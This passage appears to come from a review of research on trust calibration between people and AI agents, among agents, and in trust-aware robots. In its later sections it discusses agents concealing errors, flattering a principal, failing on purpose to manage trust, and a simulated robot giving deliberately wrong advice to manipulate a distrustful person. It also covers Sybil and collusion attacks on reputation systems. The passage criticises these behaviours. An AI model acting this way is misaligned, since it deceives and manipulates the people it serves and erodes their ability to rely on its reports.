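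In the logs, people overtrusted the agent on 55 steps, undertrusted it on 48 and were well calibrated on 41. People without a financial background who did the financial tasks overtrusted it on 20 of 27 steps and were well calibrated on none.

Ding and colleagues' method labeled every participant as undertrusting at the start of the session, even though participants had rated their intention to trust the chatbot at about 5 out of 7 on average. The initial machine score was 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Participants' initial scores came from a questionnaire and ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. A gap of more than 0.08 was enough for a label of undertrust in every scenario.

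Fifteen of the 48 undertrust labels therefore result from the choice of starting score. But the high starting score can't explain the overtrust among the financial non-experts, because it pushed labels toward undertrust. Excluding the opening steps raises their share of overtrust labels from 20 of 27 to 20 of 24. A starting score based on financial tasks might have been lower, which would probably have produced even more overtrust labels.

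Timing is a better reason to doubt those labels. The program lowers the machine score when the observer adds a flaw, before the participant has seen the flawed answer. In one legal session this widened the gap to 0.384, which shrank to 0.158 at the next step, after the participant had reacted. This delay explains some of the overtrust in the logs, but not all of it, because the human score didn't change at all after 16 of 25 flaws. The 20 steps came from three doctoral students, and observers supplied the machine scores, so they are weak evidence of how non-experts in general trust a financial chatbot.

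The gauge was also unreliable as an alarm. Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, where they considered the risk highest. But legal sessions triggered the fewest interventions (64% of steps, compared with 82% for financial tasks) because their gaps were smaller. A standing warning to check the output carefully left the human score unchanged on 21 of 26 overtrust steps.

Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust. But a correction counts as evidence of trustworthiness and raises the machine score, so the gap can narrow without participants becoming more careful. In three of the six cases, the participant's trust also rose. Ding and colleagues suggest using corrections to counter overtrust in the next version, but they concede that they haven't shown what effect the corrections have. They also propose showing no label until the system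 has enough evidence about the current task, which would have prevented the false undertrust at the start.

### Decisions without a right answer

Benk and Sokol argue that measures of calibration suit only some decisions. They imagine a hiker who comes to a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about the distance, but the path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Whether she trusted the tool the right amount explains very little about whether she decided well.

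Calibration presupposes a known right answer, such as the length of a path, but nobody at the fork could know which path would spare the hiker an injury. In their view, calibration also needs a stable benchmark, whereas people often work out what they want while deciding. Finally, it takes the decision itself as fixed, but besides choosing one of the two paths, the hiker could wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

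Benk and Sokol call situations that meet these conditions "small worlds", a term from decision theory. In a small world, people can list all the possible states and consequences, even if they still have to learn the probabilities. In a large world they can't, and trusting an adviser is only one way to cope with that. Others include following a rule and proceeding in small steps. A measure of calibration can't show whether trusting the adviser was the best option.

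Decision theorists reply that nobody can say a person decided badly unless the decision problem is defined. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, reviewed 46 studies of decisions made with AI. In 39 of them the task had a true answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one version of the experiment. Participants predicting flight delays, for example, would lack enough information if they were told that an AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are late. Hullman and colleagues say that researchers who reject this standard should defend another with equal rigour, or describe what people do without judging it.

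Benk and Sokol answer that this excludes the settings that matter most, and that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only after someone has settled the problem. Both sides think that many existing studies call trust misplaced without an adequate standard.

Decision theory can handle part of the hiker's case. It judges a choice by what the person could have known at the time, so her injury doesn't prove that she chose badly. If the tool ranked paths by length when she also cared about shelter, the payoff should have included shelter. But somebody has to think of shelter first, and a calibration score doesn't measure whether anyone did.

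The problem of a changing benchmark is harder to solve. If an agent persuades the firm to care less about its suppliers and more about its cash, delegating to the agent may look like overtrust under the firm's old goals and good calibration under its new ones. Decision theory provides no way to choose between the two. Benk and Sokol have no replacement measure either. They would judge how well the decision process reflected the person's goals, but they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

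### Which agent tasks qualify

The table applies the three conditions to some tasks that people might give an agent.

| Task | Known answer | Stable benchmark | Fixed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice that matches an order | Yes, once somebody compares the documents | Yes | Yes |
| Buy a particular kettle for under €40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix a bug that makes a test fail | For the test, but not for how easy the code will be to maintain | Mostly | Mostly |
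| Choose between internships | No | No, as the student may discover what she wants | No, as she could apply elsewhere |
| Decide whether to pay a struggling supplier early | No | Only if the firm's goals stay the same | No, as it could renegotiate or find another supplier |

Calibration scores make sense for the invoice and kettle examples. In the bug example, the firm can measure whether a developer's trust matches the agent's record of passing tests, as long as it doesn't present the result as a measure of trust in the code as a whole. In the internship and struggling supplier examples, a researcher can record how people's trust changes but has no sound basis for calling it too high or too low.

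*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studies "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent departs from how the user expected it to behave, and notes that an agent can pass a system's evaluation and still fail the user in this way. This can happen in simple tasks too, such as buying a kettle. If the firm checks only the product and the price, it will count buying the right kettle as a success even if the agent opened a credit account in the buyer's name to get a discount.

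Rules of conduct can make part of an open-ended task measurable. Nobody may ever know whether the invoice agent negotiated the best terms with a supplier, but the firm can check whether the agent kept to its spending limit and asked before signing. The firm can then ask Ruth how often she expects the agent to keep to those rules and compare her answer with the record. This works only for rules that somebody has written down. The students who used OpenClaw didn't realize they wanted to approve the email until the agent had sent it.

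## When the one who trusts is an AI system

The firm's purchasing system relies on the invoice agent too. If the agent pays a supplier late, the supplier may stop delivering. Like Ruth, the purchasing system has to decide how much of the agent's work to check. It may also receive messages from suppliers' agents it has not dealt with before. The invoice agent, in turn, has to decide whether a message signed "Ruth" comes from her. Nobody knows whether AI systems have attitudes, so researchers can only study a system's answers, actions and internal computations.

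### Small talk between two copies of a model

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) had two copies of the same model talk to each other and measured how far one came to trust the other. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and tried three ways of building trust. In the first, the copies exchanged three turns of small talk. In the second, the researchers inserted a prewritten script in which the two were, for example, podcast partners. In the third, they told the model directly that the other was, say, a trusted confidant, sometimes adding small talk.

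| Measure | What the model did | Effect of building trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Answered 18 questions from a scale for close relationships, such as "Do I behave in a consistent manner?" | GPT-4o and Gemini reported more faith in the other copy, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed |
| Investment games | Made choices in 36 games, many based on the trust game, with budgets from $10 to $100,000 | Gemini invested more, GPT-4o hardly changed, and DeepSeek invested less when the stakes were high |
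| Persuasion | Answered a contentious question after the other copy had argued against its usual answer | Every way of building trust made the models change their answers more often |

The persuasion test used the same argument each time, so any extra persuasion came from what preceded it. Stated trust had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with the other measures. Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models how much they trust each other may be misleading.

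The correlations compare versions of the small talk, scripts and instructions, with results averaged across the models. They show that stated trust is a poor guide to which version leaves a model most open to persuasion, but not that a model reporting more trust is harder to persuade, since a version could raise both measures.

All three measures also reflect things other than trust. The copy that asked the questions was asking about itself, so flattering answers may be due to sycophancy, as Buyl and colleagues suggest. Two of the 12 game designs were dictator games, which measure generosity. Even without trust-building, the models abandoned between 36% and 78% of their usual answers to the contentious yes-or-no questions. An operator who wants to know whether one agent could persuade another to make a bad payment should test that directly.

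Newer models have replaced all three, and none of the later experiments described below repeats the comparison with a questionnaire.

### Paying to check a teammate

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures how much an agent will pay to check another's work. In Chen's game, four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room, and each knows one part. An agent can spend a coin to check another part or volunteer the whole password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, called D, follows a script that determines when it is right.

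Some models check more than others regardless of what their teammates do, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, for all teammates combined.

| Model | Without memory | With memory, D always right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
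| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

When D made a mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their later checks at D. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the whole team more. Chen says Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too, but it made 2.2 checks a game after the mistake, the same number as when D never failed.

The spacing of failures also mattered. After D failed in games 1 and 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when the failures came in games 1 and 5. The Beta model, which only counts failures, would not predict this lasting difference. It arose possibly because the agents carried a written summary from game to game, and two failures in a row are easier to summarize than two isolated ones. Chen ran each pattern of failures only ten times per model.

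Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and survived least often, and 99% of its deaths occurred because nobody volunteered. This result depends on the game's rules, which penalize delay. A firm that loses little by paying a day late might prefer the cautious model.

### When a check is worth buying

In Chen's game, D was either reliable throughout or failed on a schedule, so the results can't show exactly how much checking would have been right. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) states the probabilities and costs in 324 scenarios and uses them to calculate the best choice at each of three stages. Depending on the scenario, a model could delegate work, check it, help its partner or take over. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

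In an invented example, a purchasing system estimates a 10% chance that an invoice agent has misread an order, which would cost €40. The expected loss is €4, so a perfect check for €5 is not worth buying. If the chance were 20%, the expected loss would be €8 and the check would be worth buying. But the check has no value if the purchasing system would do the same thing whatever the result.

Most models tested their partners too often. Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of 32 scenarios where it was best not to, and Gemini 3.8 Flash tested in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by 0.046.

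Yet Claude Sonnet 5 often missed information it could have gained from the work itself. In 14 of 15 scenarios, it chose the cheapest way of dividing the work, even though a slightly more expensive way would have revealed more about the partners and saved money later. When Chu and Huang offered an explicit audit in seven matched scenarios, it bought the audit every time. Measuring its trust by counting checks would have led to opposite conclusions in the two sets of scenarios.

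An agent can also respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep a partner's basic contract after a success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they paid for too much protection after both outcomes.

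These scenarios give the models the odds, but the purchasing system would have to estimate them itself. A model can still make mistakes even when it knows the odds. When Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones.

### Trust between Katherine and Alice

*Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) examined what GPT-J-6B computes when it processes text about trust. GPT-J-6B is an early open model, so anyone can inspect its internal activations (the numbers it computes at each layer). GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories in which Katherine trusts her colleague Alice and 100 that show the opposite. The researchers ran the stories through GPT-J, averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction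 in the model's activations that separates the two sets.

The researchers also found directions for related concepts and compared them with the trust direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Confidence scored 0.92, competence 0.85 and willingness to take a risk −0.85. They then averaged the scores of the concepts in each of five human theories of trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, in which trust rests on beliefs about whether the other party is competent, willing and predictable, had the highest average, 0.73. The theory of Mayer and colleagues had the lowest, 0.45.

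This ranking is sensitive to a single concept. Without benevolence, which scored −0.14, a theory by McKnight and colleagues would rise from fourth place to first, with an average of 0.83.

The direction is evidence that GPT-J processes stories about trust differently from stories about its absence, and that it represents trust as more similar to competence than to risk-taking. It is not evidence that GPT-J trusts anyone, since even a human reader can follow a story about jealousy without being jealous. To connect such a direction with reliance, researchers would have to find it in an agent that is deciding whether to check a teammate, strengthen or weaken the direction, and see whether the agent checks less or more. Debnath and colleagues suggest using these directions to steer models but did not test this.

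### Rating strangers

An agent that meets a stranger has no record of its own dealings with it. It may start from a general expectation of how trustworthy others are, which *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimates with an adapted trust game. It can also ask agents that have dealt with the stranger before. A reputation system combines their ratings into a score. The beta reputation system does this with the Beta model, starting the counts of good and bad ratings at 1 each and giving both kinds equal weight.

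Suppose three customers' agents report a total of 18 good deliveries and two bad ones by a haulier's agent. Its score is 19 / (19 + 3), or 0.86, while an agent with no ratings scores 0.5. The system can also give old ratings less weight, for example by multiplying the earlier counts by 0.9 before adding new ones.

Sometimes an AI system's only information about another party comes through a chain. In an invented example, a purchasing system asks a supplier's agent, which passes on a broker's opinion that the haulier is reliable. If each of the three links holds independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the agents all run on the same model, they may fail on the same cases, so the links are not independent. The chance could then be anything from 0.70, if their failures never coincide, to 0.90, if they always do.

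The 0.73 also understates the chance that the haulier will deliver, because a haulier can be reliable even if the recommendation is worthless. If the purchasing system would give an unknown haulier a 50% chance, its estimate should be 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.5, or 0.82. The links also concern different abilities. A supplier may deliver on time but judge brokers poorly, so its delivery record is weak evidence of how far to trust its recommendations.

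Even accurate ratings may not improve an agent's decisions. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of 20 projects. A deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted no deal. After each project, the others rated everybody using the beta system, a fixed list of criteria or criteria of their own. By the fifth project in the main setting, they rated that agent lowest in at least 82.5% of assessments with every method.

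Seeing these ratings did not significantly increase the number of deals. When the researchers also told the agents how to use the ratings, Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose by at most 16 points, although its ratings were generally more accurate. The same instructions with random ratings produced no significant gain, so the agents needed both good ratings and guidance.

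In this experiment, unlike in the study by Buyl and colleagues, agents' stated trust agreed with their behaviour. Among offers good enough to accept, agents accepted those from highly rated proposers 9 to 40 points more often than those from poorly rated ones. However, they could see their own ratings when they voted, and they had based those ratings on how others had negotiated rather than on small talk.

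With the beta system, the saboteur's average score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 because the agents reported little negative evidence against it. A complete stranger scores 0.5, so publishing the number of ratings behind each score would help other agents tell a stranger from a known saboteur.

### Fake customers and new names

The agents in that experiment kept the same names and could not invent extra voters, but agents on an open network might change their names and create fake voters. Suppose a supplier's agent has two good ratings and eight bad ones, for a score of 0.25. If it mounts a Sybil attack by creating 50 fake customers that each give it one good rating, its score rises to 0.85.

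Real customers can produce the same result by colluding. Ten suppliers' agents could praise one another and give their rivals bad ratings, and an identity check would find nothing wrong. The supplier's agent could also register under a new name and start again at 0.5, twice its old score. Under any such system, an agent gains by changing its name once its score falls below a newcomer's.

The obvious defences have drawbacks. Starting newcomers at 0.1 would make a new name less attractive, but honest newcomers would struggle to find work. A deposit that agents forfeit for cheating would discourage both fake customers and new names, but small firms might not be able to afford it. The system could accept ratings only from customers who have paid for something, but colluders could qualify by passing the same €100 back and forth. None of these defences stops an agent from earning a good score on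 €50 orders and then cheating on one for €50,000.

### Registries for agents

Several organisations have proposed registries that would at least make agents identifiable. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five approaches.

| Approach | What others can check |
|---|---|
| MCP Registry, for tools that agents use | That the publisher controls a GitHub account and, for some names, a web domain |
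| A2A Agent Cards | The agent's own description of its skills, at a standard web address |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | Who signed a record, and whether it has changed since |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Whether a company's directory lists the agent and what access it allows |
| NANDA AgentFacts | Whether signed credentials support particular claims about the agent |

*AgentHub* (2025) proposes storing each version of an agent's description with a digital fingerprint, which other agents can recompute to detect any change. A rating could then refer to one version of an agent rather than to its name, which could help when the agent is updated. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), which includes a test on an Alibaba Cloud platform, adds certificates, expiry dates and a log of registrations. These checks can establish who registered an agent and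 whether its description is intact, but not whether the agent is good at its job.

ERC-8004, a standard that reached the main Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, has separate registries for identity, reputation and verified work. The survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 530,266 registered identities across 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. One owner can register many agents, so this count does not measure how many independent parties are behind them.

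The legal proposal *How to Count AIs* (2026) would have agents do business through entities called "A-corps", with a public registry that traces their owners. An owner's bad ratings could then still count against them under a new name, if the registry could detect people registering on someone else's behalf.

### What an agent knows about its principals

The invoice agent can trust Ruth too much or too little. If it trusts any message that carries her name, it will pay forged invoices. If it asks her to prove every instruction, it will save her little or no work.

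Authentication gives the agent evidence of where an instruction came from. Shen and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses verifiable credentials to limit what an agent may spend on a user's behalf. With a credential that set a €4,000 limit, the invoice agent could check that the authority came from Ruth's account and that a payment was within the limit. But it could not tell whether a thief was using her account or whether she had understood what she signed.

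Ruth's past instructions also provide evidence. Suppose she has always insisted on a delivery note, but one evening the agent receives an instruction from her account to skip it for a new supplier with a foreign bank account. A thief may have taken over her account, someone may be pressuring her, or she may have a good reason. The agent should contact her another way before it pays.

The agent also has to consider why someone is telling it something. Chu and Huang cite work by Wu and colleagues in which models could take a speaker's motives into account in controlled tasks, but did so less consistently with realistic advertising. They also cite a study by Lerman and Dover of how a person's competence, benevolence, integrity and demographic traits affect models' trust. Mayer and colleagues proposed the first three as grounds for trust. Demographic traits are a poor substitute for these. If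 the agent doubted Ruth's instructions because of her age, it would treat her unfairly and ignore better evidence, such as her past instructions.

### Promises to an agent

Principals can also make promises to an agent. Suppose the firm promises the invoice agent that a person will read every concern it raises before a disputed payment goes out. Between people, such a promise is more credible if the person making it would be worse off for breaking it and the other person would find out.

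The agent may have no way to find out whether the firm kept its promise. A model remembers earlier conversations only if somebody supplies a record of them, and here the firm that made the promise also keeps the record. It could give the agent a false history of kept promises, much as Buyl and colleagues gave models scripts containing replies the models had never written. An outside auditor could keep a signed log of which concerns people had read, and hold a deposit that the firm would lose if it ignored a concern. But if the firm controls the software through which the agent reads the log, it could falsify what the agent sees.

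Experiments make it harder to be honest with models. Buyl and colleagues told one copy of each model that it was in an experiment, but not the copy whose trust they were measuring. Researchers often need to conceal a test because a model that knows about it may behave differently. But if a developer presents invented situations and real promises in the same way, the model has little reason to believe the promises. The developer could reserve a signed channel in which it never lies, even in tests, though one exposed lie there would give later models a reason to doubt the channel.

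The invoice agent may raise more concerns after the firm's promise because it trusts the firm, or only because the wording encouraged it to speak up. To test this, researchers could adapt Chen's method by giving the same promise to agents whose records show that the firm kept its past promises, broke them or made none. If the agents with records of kept promises raised the most concerns and those with records of broken promises the fewest, they would be responding to the firm's record and not only to its words.

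The firm could use that result to judge whether keeping its promises makes the agent more forthcoming. Breaking a promise could also wrong the agent if the agent has interests of its own, but the experiment could not determine whether it does.

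## Judging actions by their effect on trust

Suppose the invoice agent discovers that it paid a €180 bill twice last month, and neither Ruth nor the supplier has noticed. If the agent tells Ruth, she will probably trust it less, but if it keeps quiet, her trust won't change. An agent that can predict its principal's trust can take this into account when choosing its actions, and researchers have built robots that do. Whether an agent should do this depends on which effects on trust count as good.

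### Three standards

The simplest idea, the trust standard, is that an action should raise trust:

change in trust = expected trust after the action − expected trust after the default action

The default is what the agent would have done without considering trust. Changing the default can turn a gain into a loss, but it can't change which of two actions scores higher, because the formula subtracts the same figure from both. The choice of default therefore matters most for a rule such as "never lower trust".

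The gap standard is that an action should bring trust closer to what the agent deserves:

change in gap = expected |trust − trustworthiness| after the action − expected |trust − trustworthiness| after the default action

A negative result is good because it means the gap between the principal's trust and the agent's trustworthiness has narrowed. But if the agent estimates its own trustworthiness, the estimate isn't independent. The formula can also reward an agent for getting worse. If Ruth expects the agent to get 80% of payments right and it gets 95% right, it could close the gap by making more mistakes that she won't notice. The standard therefore needs an extra condition that the action must not make the agent less trustworthy.

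Under the disclosure standard, an action passes if the principal would trust the agent at least as much after seeing the action and the agent's real reason for it as she would after seeing the default action and the real reason for that. Both actions must be disclosed, because otherwise admitting the double payment would fail simply for revealing an error that silence would have hidden.

### Four cases

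The table applies the standards to four things the invoice agent might do. The defaults are staying silent rather than reporting the error, giving an honest opinion rather than flattering, obeying rather than refusing, and making a normal effort rather than failing deliberately.

| Action | Trust standard | Gap standard | Disclosure standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit an error nobody noticed | Usually against | For, if Ruth overtrusts the agent | For |
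| Flatter Ruth | For, if she believes it | For, if she undertrusts the agent | Against |
| Refuse an improper instruction | Against, for the person refused | Depends on what that person expected | For, if that person is reasonable |
| Fail on purpose | Against | For, if she overtrusts the agent and only competence counts | Against, unless she agreed to it |

In the Beta model, admitting the double payment could lower Ruth's trust from 0.80 to 0.62. If the agent gets 70% of payments right, her trust moves slightly closer to the truth. If it gets 90% right, the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.28, so under the gap standard the agent should hide the error. This is a serious defect, because an agent that is better than its principal believes could conceal its mistakes and still meet the standard. Measuring honesty separately would help, since the admission may raise Ruth's trust in the agent's reports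 while lowering her trust in its payments. Under the disclosure standard, she compares an agent that reported an error with one that made the same error and hid it, and the agent that reported it is clearly better.

Flattery gets the opposite results. Ruth drafts a rude letter to a supplier, and the agent calls it firm but fair. If she had trusted the agent too little, the compliment might raise her trust to the right level, but that trust would be as unwarranted as Miriam's. It would probably not survive if she learned that the agent thought the letter was rude and praised it to please her.

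A refusal is harder to judge by its effect on trust. Suppose the firm's owner tells the agent to put a false date on an invoice so that it falls in the previous tax year. If the agent refuses, the owner will trust it less to do as he says, while the accountant may trust it more. Telling the owner the reason may not restore his trust, because he already knows the date is false. The disclosure standard gives the right answer only if it ignores trust he had no right to place in the agent. The definition of trustworthiness already includes that limit, but somebody then has to decide what the owner may rightly expect before measuring his trust.

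Suppose Ruth approves foreign invoices without reading them, even though the agent handles them badly. The agent could misfile a few stationery bills to get her to start checking its work. This might correct her overtrust, but if she found out, she would ask why it hadn't just told her to check the foreign invoices. She would react differently if the firm had agreed to plant errors to test its reviewers.

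### A robot that plans around trust

Deliberate failure has a precedent in robotics. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot arm and a person clear a table holding three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the arm moves towards an object, the person can let it continue or take the object herself. The team earns or loses points depending on the result.

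| Result | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves it successfully | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. The robot can see which objects are left but not how much the person trusts it, which the model treats as a level from 1 to 7. Like the OPTIMo model, the POMDP keeps a probability for each level and updates these probabilities during the task, in this case after every object. The robot then chooses the action with the highest expected points over the rest of the task. Trust earns no points itself, but it affects later interventions, so the robot takes into account how each action would change trust.

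To make such a plan, the robot needs to know how trust changes and how it affects people's choices. The researchers estimated both from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot, decided when to intervene and rated their trust after each object. In the resulting model, the chance that a person leaves the robot alone is

1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = c × points for success + (1 − c) × points for failure

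The person's estimate of the robot's chance of success is c, which rises with trust. For illustration, suppose a trusting person puts it at 90% for every object and a doubtful person at 70%. The formula gives these chances of leaving the robot alone:

| Object | Trusting person | Doubtful person |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 71% | 67% |
| Can | 80% | 55% |
| Glass | 86% | 35% |

Trust hardly affects whether a person lets the robot move a bottle, but it more than doubles the chance that she lets it move the glass. The robot can therefore learn more about her trust from the glass. If it starts out considering both people equally likely and she lets it move a bottle, the probability that she is the trusting one rises only from 50% to 52%. It rises to 59% with the can and 71% with the glass.

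The evidence that including trust improves the model is modest. A version without trust fitted the participants' choices almost as well, with a log-likelihood (a measure of fit, where higher is better) of −156.40, compared with −153.37 for the version with trust. The version with trust also has at least three more parameters, and extra parameters usually improve a fit a little even when they represent nothing real.

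### Bottles before the glass

The researchers then tested the plan on new participants, 201 online and 20 in a room with a real robot. About half of each group worked with the trust-aware robot, and the rest with one that ignored trust. The robot that ignored trust went for the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. The trust-aware robot moved the three bottles first and left the glass until last. Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention lost the team points.

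| Object | Interventions online | Interventions with the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 54% lower | 100% lower |
| Glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |

These are relative reductions, comparing the trust-aware robot with the other one. With ten people in each group and one glass per person, a 71% reduction matches a drop from seven interventions to two. Teams with the trust-aware robot also scored significantly more points in both experiments.

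Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two robots. The researchers' explanation is that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so trust in the other robot rose sharply when people let it move the glass first. The trust-aware robot's advantage therefore came from reaching for the glass after people had already seen it succeed.

The experiments don't show that the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust, because they didn't include a robot with a fixed rule to start with the cheapest objects. Such a robot would have moved the objects in the same order. Estimating trust from behaviour is more useful when the right action varies from person to person.

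Starting with the bottles should pass the disclosure standard, because few people would mind learning that the robot began with easy objects so that they could watch it work. Starting there could still mislead them if the robot were good with bottles and bad with glasses, just as domestic invoices could mislead Ruth about foreign ones.

### Deliberate failure in simulation

If a robot drops the glass 90% of the time, the team does better when the person intervenes. Letting the robot try yields an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9, or −7.8 points, whereas the team loses nothing if the person takes the glass. The researchers computed a new plan for this robot, allowed it to fail on purpose with any object, and cut the points for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3.

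The robot starts with the can to test the person's trust. If she takes the can, the robot infers that her trust is already low and moves on to the glass without failing on purpose. If she leaves it alone, the robot infers that her trust is high and deliberately fails with the bottles. When it then reaches for the glass, she is likely to stop it.

The plan sacrifices the bottles because they are worth few points. Failing with all three loses 0.9 points. Ignoring the small discount that the model applies to later points, this is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an intervention over the glass by about 12 percentage points. At the original value of one point per bottle, it would have to raise that chance by about 38 percentage points.

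The study compared this plan with one that maximised trust instead of points. The trust-maximising robot starts with the glass because initial trust is low enough that the person may well intervene, and a failure lowers trust less before trust has had time to grow. Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the points-maximising plan averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising plan −1.65, so the trust standard produced worse results than a plan that sometimes lowers trust.

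No participant worked with a robot following either plan. The simulated people behaved according to the model estimated from the online participants. The finding that maximising trust can harm performance came from these simulations, although Guo and colleagues, who applied the Beta model to robotics, later credited it to a study of human subjects. Real people might switch the robot off after three dropped bottles, which the model does not include as an option.

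The case for deliberate failure also depends on what else the robot can do. This arm could not speak, and it had to attempt every object on the table. A robot that could display "I usually drop glasses" could get the person to intervene without failing on purpose, and it would lower her trust only where she should trust it less. An AI agent that can write to its principal can give the same kind of warning.

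### Bad advice to someone who does the opposite

Guo and colleagues' *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* shows how rewarding a robot only for the task can lead it to exploit a person's distrust. In the simulation, a robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. The combined penalty for injury and lost time is 110 points for entering a dangerous site without the gear and 50 points for wearing it at a safe site.

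The simulated person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to her trust. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what she does otherwise: "disuse", in which she ignores the robot and relies on an earlier, less accurate threat report, and "reverse psychology", in which she does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Under reverse psychology, a person's trust of 0.2 is as useful to the robot as a trust of 0.8. At 0.2, if the robot calculates that she should wear the gear, it advises her not to, and she puts it on with probability 0.8. When that advice turns out to be wrong, her trust falls further and her behaviour becomes even easier to predict. The worst level for the robot is 0.5, where she is equally likely to obey or defy it. Failures change trust twice as much as successes in this simulation, so the robot can move her trust away from 0.5 fastest by lowering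 it. Near 0.5, it therefore gives bad advice on purpose.

This behaviour disappears when the robot assumes disuse, because a distrustful person then ignores its advice and it does better by keeping her trust. But when Guo and colleagues made the robot treat the earlier report as more accurate, it preferred to be distrusted. That result is less worrying, since a person with better information than the robot should ignore its advice.

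To discourage the manipulation, they added a bonus to the reward:

reward at site k = task reward + bonus(k) if the robot's action gains trust

The bonus at site k is 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)) points, which is about 30 at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the fifteenth. The decline is meant to make the robot establish trust early and then concentrate on the task. It also leaves a weakness at the last site, where the robot has almost no bonus to earn and no later trust to protect, so it still gives a distrustful person the opposite of its real advice.

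The table gives average results over 10,000 runs for a robot that has an accurate scanner and assumes reverse psychology. Scores are negative because they add up injuries and delays.

| Starting trust | What a distrustful person really does | Score without bonus | Score with bonus | Final trust without / with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | The opposite | −798 | −801 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
| 0.67 | Ignores the robot | −716 | −698 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
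| 0.33 | The opposite | −768 | −833 | 0.22 / 0.35 |
| 0.33 | Ignores the robot | −809 | −763 | 0.22 / 0.35 |

When trust starts high, the bonus barely lowers the score. When trust starts low and people do the opposite of what the robot recommends, the bonus worsens the score by 65 points, or about 8%. But if they only ignore the robot, trying to manipulate them was a mistake, and the bonus improves the score by 46 points. The evidence Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology concerns people dealing with other people. For a designer who doesn't know how users will respond to a robot they distrust, the bonus looks like a precaution with little downside.

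Copying this reward for an AI agent would be risky, though. In the simulation, the robot gains trust at a site exactly when its advice matches whether there was a threat, so the bonus for gaining trust rewards being right. Ruth, unlike the simulated person, can be charmed. If the firm rewarded the invoice agent whenever her trust rose, it would be rewarding flattery as well as accuracy.

### Trust as a requirement

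In a later experiment with people, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) made trust a requirement instead of a reward (*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*). Their self-driving car chooses a route through a town where it may meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. The driver can take over at any of these, and her trust changes with whether she does and how well the car handles the situation.

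In one example, a car must visit three junctions in order without letting its driver's trust fall below 2 out of 7. When it reaches the last junction, there must also be at least a 50% chance that her trust is 6 or higher. Since the car can't observe trust, these conditions apply to its estimates of her trust. It picks the route most likely to satisfy them all.

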